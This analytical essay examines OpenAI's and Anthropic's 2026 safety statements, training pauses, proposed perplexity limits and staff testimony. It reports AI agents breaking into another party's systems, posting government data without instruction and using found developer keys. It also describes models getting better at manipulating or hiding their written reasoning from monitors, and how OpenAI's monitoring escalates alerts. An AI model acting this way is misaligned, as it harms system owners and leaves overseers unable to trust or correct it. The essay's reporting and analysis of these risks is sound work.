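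OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

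The two-week halt is only modest evidence of caution, because a company whose agents had just broken into someone else's systems would have had to repair its own anyway. The postponed run and the monitoring bill are better evidence, because a leader who put speed first would probably have made only the repairs.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". Four days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI also told Axios that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, 16 days after the post.

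### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, made the most detailed case for slowing down that anyone at OpenAI published that autumn. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist. He wrote on 6 September that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that he was concerned nobody was prepared. His argument goes roughly like this:

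1. Developers train a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but a smarter model will meet situations they did not. The agents in the Hugging Face incident respected a rule against manipulating people, yet did other things that went against the spirit of their training.
2. Nobody has a good theory of when a model's values will carry over to new situations, so researchers have to watch what it does.
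3. OpenAI's main way of watching is to read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. The company tries not to train this reasoning directly, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it.
4. This method is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing anything down.
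5. Confidence in safety should therefore limit how fast labs scale up.

Altman had said it was time to slow down. Pachocki explained which safeguard was weakening and why, and outside researchers can test that kind of claim.

He also said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. He accepted that need but called racing forward at all costs absurd.

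Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, which worried him, because he believed there was no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI had put less effort into mathematics for this reason. He added that greatly accelerating research was not necessarily the right choice for the field collectively. Amodei was in much the same position.

Near the end, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The phrase "for much longer" allows some more time at maximum speed, but he did not say how much. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", without saying what would make this necessary. He also hoped for voluntary slowdowns until labs had common safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies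 could enforce.

OpenAI published figures about its own research on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, reported that OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. These figures show that OpenAI was speeding up, which supports Pachocki's warning, since the warning would make little sense if research were moving at its old pace. Constantin, however, thought they weakened the case for a slowdown.

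### What Altman told staff, Amodei and the public

A few days later Altman discussed slowing down at a company-wide meeting, and Bloomberg obtained an account. Two summaries of Bloomberg's report differ slightly. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) says OpenAI is open to slowing "alongside other leading labs", while The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) says "potentially alongside other labs". The first wording could mean that OpenAI would slow down only if other labs did, whereas the second leaves room for it to act alone, as it had in August. Altman had reason to reassure his staff, because a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned days earlier and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing.

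On 12 September Altman answered Amodei's first essay within hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and said he would share more soon.

Altman then published a longer post declaring OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity". According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he named two dangers, that people might lose control of the future to AI and that one company or country might use AI to impose its views on everybody else. The second danger limits what Altman can accept as a remedy for the first, because a slowdown that left a single lab far ahead would address only the first.

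The post ranks safety against competition much more clearly than "The Gentle Singularity". Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure" could excuse recklessness, and that alignment and monitoring had to stay ahead of what models can do. He accepted that pacing means going more slowly than OpenAI could, but said it did not mean stopping. He thought labs could start without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules. In an interview reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

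His one concrete example was that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that should make a model significantly more capable. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the run will be safe enough. Older safety policies mostly dealt with finished models. The change is an improvement if the risk comes from models still in the lab, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. But a company that writes and judges its own safety cases can always find them convincing, so their value depends heavily on whether the promised evaluators get to see them.

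### The September pause

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. In another, they used developer keys they had found to collect data from the Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months, after the one in July that followed the Hugging Face incident.

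The pause is the closest match between OpenAI's words and its conduct in these months. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had written that capabilities must not get ahead of monitoring, and OpenAI stopped training when its agents did things it had not asked for. OpenAI was not under orders to stop, and President Trump said that week that America would not be "putting on brakes".

A company that cared mainly about its reputation might also have paused, since its agents had been looking around government websites and lawmakers were already demanding a slowdown. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. The company would judge its own confidence and gave no minimum length, so a three-day pause could meet that condition as well as a three-month one.

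In October, discussion inside OpenAI turned to pacing across the industry. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals that AI companies had been discussing. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would find pacing hard, and getting every frontier developer to agree on a method even harder. A shared limit requires a quantity that all the labs can measure, and Pachocki suggested one in November.

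### Perplexity as a shared limit

Perplexity is a measure of how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers then calculate the score in four steps:

1. Note the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next.
2. Take the negative logarithm of each probability, which is large when the model was surprised.
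3. Average these numbers over the whole text.
4. Take the exponential of the average.

The score for a text of N tokens is exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N), where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 scores 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 also scores 4, because the logarithms average to ln 0.25. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

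OpenAI reports the average from step 3, called log-perplexity. This is the same as the pretraining loss that Kaplan later published for Anthropic. The first column of numbers below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns can be calculated from it if OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
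|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

The differences look small because much of any text is easy to predict. To improve further, a model has to get better at the hard parts, such as the next line of a proof.

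Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from the kind of prediction perplexity measures, so labs should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. With a perplexity limit, a lab can track the score during training and stop when the model reaches the agreed level. The score also reflects better methods, not only bigger computers. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred a perplexity limit to a limit on computing power because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If models are becoming harder to monitor partly because better pretraining lets them reason without writing out their steps, a limit on pretraining would also address one of the causes.

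The score's biggest drawback, which Kaplan also raised, is that it misses everything after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which made them far more capable. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

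Scores are also hard to compare between labs, because each lab divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 8 for each. If the first model splits the sentence into ten tokens and the second into eight, the first scores 0.8 and the second 1.0, a bigger gap than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Labs could fix this by averaging over characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

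Cheating would be easy without embedded evaluators. A lab usually wants its model to do well on tests, but under a limit it would want the model to do worse. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.69, where higher is worse. If the lab shifts a tenth of the probability in each prediction onto nonsense, the score rises to about 0.80, but the model is as capable as before because the lab can undo the change at any time. Embedded evaluators could catch this, so the two ideas work better together.

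Nobody knows where to set the limit either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI extrapolated its expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 from a few models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that even the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement method. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

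Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024 and has often criticised it since, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures 12 days later.

### "People must remain in control of the future"

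Altman had been speaking on the theme of OpenAI's 30 November statement for weeks before it appeared. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reported similar remarks in early November. On 18 November he told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI, but that they differed on the risks and the safeguards (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)). If they did differ, that would help explain why the statement, which both men signed, is firm about the goal but vague about the means.

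OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opens with the belief that AI should maximise human empowerment and that people should stay in control. Altman and Brockman give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, which is slightly at odds with their request that competitors accept common limits.

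*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the strongest sentence, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future by building it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. OpenAI has called itself a superintelligence research company, so giving up superintelligence would mean giving up its main project. Altman did not offer to give up this much for safety in any of his earlier essays.

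But Altman and Brockman's sentence rules out surrendering control, which hardly anyone openly proposes. It doesn't settle harder cases, where the outcome is uncertain. Suppose OpenAI thinks its next system has a 3% chance of permanently escaping human control. A strict reader could take the sentence to forbid building the system, because doing so surrenders control in 3% of possible futures, while a lenient reader could take it to allow building the system, because OpenAI expects to keep control.

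They propose two principles for shared standards:

- There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.
- Before crossing each new capability threshold, a lab should have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards.

The argument for the first principle is new for Altman, who in "The Gentle Singularity" asked only for alignment before wide release. He and Brockman now argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding, so solving alignment is not enough to justify building something much smarter than people. The proposed limit is also new. In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested limiting how much frontier capability grows each year, which would still let AI reach any level eventually. Limiting capability relative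 to people could hold it at one level for as long as necessary.

The practical difference depends on how quickly the limit loosens. Suppose labs agree not to go below a log-perplexity of 0.70, and lower that floor by 0.02 each time they become more confident in their safeguards. The floor will hardly restrain anyone if they become more confident every month, but it will be a permanent stop if they never do. Allowing for more capable people makes the limit even easier to loosen, because better AI tools make people more capable, so smarter AI could help justify even smarter AI.

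Altman and Brockman give no number for the limit, no list of thresholds and no timetable. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, but it is badly suited to comparing AI with people. Language models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago, before anyone would have called them superintelligent, so a human score would not be a useful reference point. Labs would have to choose a level by some other means and then express it in perplexity.

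| Question | "An Alien Mind" (6 September) | "Team Humanity" post (mid-September) | "People must remain in control of the future" (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk? | Self-improving AI that people can't monitor | Loss of control; concentrated power | AI too far beyond people to control, even if aligned |
| What order or condition? | Scale only as fast as confidence in safety allows | Alignment and monitoring ahead of capabilities, whatever the competition | Human control before superintelligence |
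| What would make OpenAI stop? | Too little confidence in safety; no test | No threshold stated | Lack of safeguards at a threshold; thresholds still to be set |
| What cost? | Holding back "as needed" | Slower progress; safety cases and monitoring | Possibly superintelligence itself; nothing immediate |
| Who can check, and when? | Auditors, governments or international bodies; no date | Independent auditors; no date | Labs, once they agree on standards; no date |
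| What was the company selling? | GPT-6 Astra, three days old | GPT-6 Astra, with a stock market listing in preparation | GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks old |

### Two readings, and GPT-6.2

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the November statement "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). This is close to right about what the text requires of OpenAI today, but a little harsh on the second principle. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives that principle equal prominence. Its duty to prove safeguards before each step up would bind OpenAI if somebody else decided what counted as proof.

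A sceptic can also point to the product releases. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by 18 November, less than eight weeks after it paused training and less than two weeks before it called for limits. Pretraining improved steeply in 2026, according to OpenAI's own perplexity data. On Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz described a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. OpenAI also had good reason to sound careful, since it was preparing to sell shares after a difficult summer. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) presented the August interview as part of the run-up to the listing, and quoted Altman's admission that "we clearly had some missteps as a company".

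The case that OpenAI's leaders put safety first relies more on their conduct than on the statement. OpenAI twice stopped training without waiting for rivals, kept its largest run on hold, paid for expensive monitoring and gave competitors information they wanted. Altman also told staff much the same thing as he told the public, although he must have known that a company-wide meeting could leak. If 60 of 100 leaders who put safety first would have done all this, and 25 of 100 who put speed first, then someone who initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI's leaders put safety first should now raise it to about 70%. The estimate of 25 is this high because the pauses followed public embarrassments, when even a reckless company might have stopped for a while.

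The release of GPT-6.2 does not show whether OpenAI slowed down. Altman had said that pacing did not mean stopping, so releasing a new model broke no promise. But OpenAI never said how fast it would have gone without the pauses, so outsiders had almost no way to check whether it was going more slowly than it could. GPT-6.2 may have come out a month later than it otherwise would have, or on the original date. If the shared limits had already existed, outsiders could at least have asked whether GPT-6.2 was within them.

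## How employees read their leaders' texts

Many of OpenAI's employees knew its original plans, so they could judge how much the pauses had slowed it down. Staff at a frontier lab can compare what their leaders write with what the company does, which makes their testimony valuable. But they are not neutral, because they chose to work there and most of them own shares.

### What staff can see

Computing budgets are one of the easiest things to compare with a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase that the blogger paddo (2026) recalled in *I Agree With Jacob*.

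Staff also know what the company is training. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold. Ten days later it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, but it didn't tell reporters until 8 September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). This didn't contradict the announcement, because the August halt covered only certain runs. But employees could consider the halt and the new run together before readers of the announcement knew about the new run.

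Insiders may also know the reasons for a decision. In October, Amodei listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the costs were substantial but thought other considerations had left the company no choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. People who worked on the Mythos launch would know whether the model was otherwise ready.

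Staff also see what happens to colleagues who object. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. They may have been vague because of the agreements or because they didn't know much.

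Many employees know little about their company as a whole. Ivan Vendrov had a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he describes a company with "many silos and secrets" and says he has very little idea what was happening there overall.

### Recruits who believed the texts

Leaders' texts influence who joins a company. Amodei says many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice. As part of his "race to the top", he asks them to point out that practice to the companies they turned down. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, found that Amodei had given a fuller account at a conference in 2024. He said he tells recruits to put their reasons in a document, and that after five of these the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has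 a team doing the same thing.

He has told this story consistently for two years, but it makes his own company look good, and a rival might have set up such a team anyway.

Recruiting people through a leader's statements about safety gives a company some reason to keep its word. If it drops the practice that attracted them, they will probably notice, and other labs would be glad to hire them. That makes the statements slightly more credible. But the people in the best position to check the statements are also people who found them convincing when they joined. If most of Anthropic's staff agree with Amodei's essays, this may show only that the company hires people who agree with them.

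Conversations, as well as essays, can persuade recruits. Vendrov was leaning towards a job at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov later thought this was the moment he decided to join Anthropic.

### Shares and loyalty

Fore reports that when Anthropic listed its shares, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, were worth over $100 million, so the average is a poor guide to what a recent recruit holds. Still, somebody with $40 million in shares would lose $400,000 if the share price fell 1%.

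Owning equity gives employees a financial reason to keep quiet about problems. It may also give them a reason to praise the company's caution, since the shares rose after Amodei announced a six-week delay. Anthropic's recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as the co-founders had. Such a pledge weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, because donors also want more to give away.

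Loyalty may matter even more than money. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) argues that the company will generally do whatever increases its power, provided that its people can still see themselves as the good guys. Vendrov doesn't think they are pretending, and he says Anthropic has made "serious sacrifices" to live up to that self-image. If he is right, a chief executive's essay about responsibility partly serves to reassure the staff. His theory is hard to test, because a company that really put safety first would make many of the same sacrifices.

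### The statement of July 2026

Employees of several labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in late July 2026. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

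The signatories included Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, Shengjia Zhao. Leike, by then at Anthropic, signed too. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on 28 July had 1,134 signatures:

| Employer | Signatures | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
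| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

By 2 August there were 1,324, Willison (2026) noted.

The statement says that the world may need the option to buy time, and it asks a government to help create it. It doesn't ask any company to slow down, so a leader who put speed first could have signed it comfortably. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, Anthropic endorsed it as a company, and Altman called it "very important" and said OpenAI had helped draft it.

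Almost a quarter of the 1,134 staff who signed (267) did so anonymously, even though signing seems to carry little risk for staff too, at least where their bosses had also signed. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may have wanted to avoid attention. Published figures for Anthropic's headcount in late 2026 range from 3,500 to 5,300, so its 533 signatures represent roughly 10% to 15% of its staff. Anthropic's large share of the list could mean that its employees worry more, but they were also agreeing with their chief executive.

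The signatories' comments show that they agreed on little. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google mainly wanted people to introduce AI more thoughtfully. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating "common knowledge", meaning that everyone worried about the pace could now see how many others were too.

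### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

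Coxon also wrote that executives choose phrases that sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". If that is true, their essays probably understate how worried they are, which counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing.

He gave up money to say so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI equity, which gave him a reason not to attack OpenAI.

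But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners. He also thought that what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped staff justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but not that Anthropic had broken a promise.

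Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days later, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But they implicitly disagreed about whether the criticism applied to Anthropic. Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI by name, while Amodei wrote that his company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit" and blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse. Coxon had also suggested that the labs might need a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wanted only pacing.

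paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon was kinder. In an interview reported in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), he called the essay "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted.

Outsiders can learn less from one public resignation than the attention it gets suggests. Suppose a careful lab has 3,500 employees, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of quitting in public protest in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 83%. At a careless lab of the same size, where each employee's chance is 1 in 500, at least one such resignation is almost certain. Knowing that at least one person quit therefore barely helps distinguish the two labs. The number of resignations is more useful, because the careful lab should average about two a year and the careless one seven.

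Mrinank Sharma also left Anthropic publicly in February of that year. Northeast Herald's *Mrinank Sharma AI expert walks away from Anthropic reveals surprising reason* reports that his letter described how difficult it was to let values truly guide actions. This description is too general to compare with any particular decision.

### Colleagues who stayed

Coxon's posts were unusual because people still working at the labs publicly agreed with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was clearly on track to align superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The News International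 reported that Julie Steele, a safety employee at OpenAI, agreed that a slowdown was needed.

Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had kept to themselves once they see others do it. Suppose ten researchers want a slowdown. The first will say so regardless, the second only if one colleague has, the third only if two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first had stayed quiet, the other nine would have too, even though they held the same opinions. The silence of most staff after earlier resignations is therefore weak evidence that they were content. The July statement may have made speaking up easier, because it had already shown employees how many colleagues were worried.

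Hubinger and Marks give good evidence that the fear in their leaders' essays is real, but neither listed decisions that fulfilled the leaders' promises. Former employees give more specific praise. Vendrov credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, and Shaya Zarkesh credits it with letting evaluators in, delaying pretraining and moving researchers to safety work. Both men are critical of the company, so their praise is more convincing than the same praise from a loyal employee.

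Other employees have doubts but have not left. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarised an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders were too focused on winning to care. Some wanted to halt all new training, while others were confident that people would always be able to control AI. Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying a pretraining run. The company had planned to start the run in November, so the article probably didn't cause the delay, but pressure from staff may have contributed.

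### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, first published on 26 November, does not accuse Amodei of insincerity. He is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he thinks this is part of the problem:

1. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like an altruistic thing to do.
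2. It then becomes easier to justify weakening a safety commitment that might cost the company its position.
3. The argument works only if the rivals are worse, so staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them.
4. Labs need some trust in each other to agree on a slowdown, and this distrust gets in the way.

Zarkesh supports the second step by describing how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, a change that TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates to February 2026. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility. Either account could explain the dropped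 commitment, but Zarkesh's also explains why several changes went in the same direction.

The third step is harder to assess, because Anthropic's people might distrust OpenAI for good reasons. Zarkesh's main evidence is his own experience. He wrote that he did not realise how much motivated reasoning had affected him until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. Those people may have influenced him too, and someone who has quit has a motive to believe that quitting was right. But he worked at Anthropic long enough to have earned shares, so criticising it was probably against his financial interest.

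If Zarkesh is right, checking whether an executive is sincere will not reveal this bias, because the executive shares it. The bias also limits what rivals can achieve through essays. Altman and Amodei had been answering each other in public for more than two months, and both said they wanted to slow down. Zarkesh thinks that even with outside evaluators, an agreement will involve judgement calls, and each lab will have to trust the others to keep to its spirit.

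Zarkesh was therefore more impressed by OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures. He called it "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might favour a perplexity limit out of self-interest. Anthropic published its own figures eight days after his letter appeared, which is a little evidence against his fear that it could not extend trust to a rival. But Kaplan also explained the drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity. Zarkesh had predicted reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and had warned that even Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its commercial interests. He had raised one of Kaplan's objections himself, so that objection alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was motivated by the argument or by its commercial interests.

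## How outsiders infer a lab's priorities from these texts

Zarkesh could compare his chief executive's essays with nearly two years of his own experience. Most people who judge AI companies have never worked at one, so they rely on the published texts, the products and whatever reporters or the company disclose. They disagree sharply about what these show.

Anthropic's share sale prompted more than 90 people to sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. The signatories include Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who both fear that AI could kill everyone. But Guillaume Verdon, best known for wanting AI development to go faster,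 also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

Critics this different probably don't share one theory of Anthropic's motives, and their accusations need different evidence. For example, a company can use a real danger as marketing, and a leader who sincerely fears AI can still put winning first.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

The simplest cynical theory is that safety warnings are marketing, since a model dangerous enough to frighten banks must be good enough for office work. Ben Thompson was sympathetic to this theory in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in his technology business newsletter, Stratechery. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to make publicly available. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. The warning had publicized the product during those months, before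 most people could use it.

Other critics think the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of trying to stifle open models. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he argued that treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would hurt American companies that build on them, such as Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor.

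The antitrust charge can hold even if no one is lying about the danger. Suppose two labs each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $10 billion, they keep the same customers and each saves $10 billion. Neither will cut alone, because the other would then take its customers. If an agreement to go slower were legal, it would raise both labs' profits, whether or not it made anyone safer.

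This theory also predicts that a company hoping for such profits won't slow down before it has an agreement. But OpenAI halted some of its training in the summer and again in September, and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run in November, all without an agreement. These were small sacrifices, and OpenAI's came after embarrassing incidents, but they count against the theory that the labs only wanted a cartel.

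### Alexander's three replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers three theories about the warnings: that they are hype, that they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, and that they are a bid for regulatory capture. He argues that all three are "clearly false."

He begins with experts who don't work for the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now warn the public. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried.

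The survey is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger, but weaker evidence about why they talk about it, because a warning can be accurate and still promote the company. The survey may also overstate the concern if worried researchers were more willing to answer it.

Alexander's second reply is that the leaders said the same things before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, and a 62-page record of the discussion survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate instead of racing. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei published recognisably the same plan nine years later.

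This is the best of the three replies, because nobody in 2013 could have been preparing for a stock market listing in 2026. It works less well for Altman, whose first warnings came less than a year before he co-founded OpenAI. It also doesn't rule out that a company repeats a sincere warning more loudly when doing so helps sales.

His third reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". This is a fairly convincing answer to the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that persuades officials its products are dangerous may lose the right to sell them. The American government has already blocked one Anthropic model, Fable 5, in what *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion". The reply is less convincing as an answer to the charge of hype. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped after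 Amodei announced a delay on safety grounds, so investors, at least, don't seem to punish this kind of talk.

Alexander shows that Amodei, at least, has long been sincere about the danger, but not that he would put safety before speed. Sincerity may even make it easier to put speed first. Thompson argues, in a passage reproduced in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company believes them. If its people think that nobody else takes superintelligence seriously enough, that belief "excuses decision after decision", including decisions that happen to help the business.

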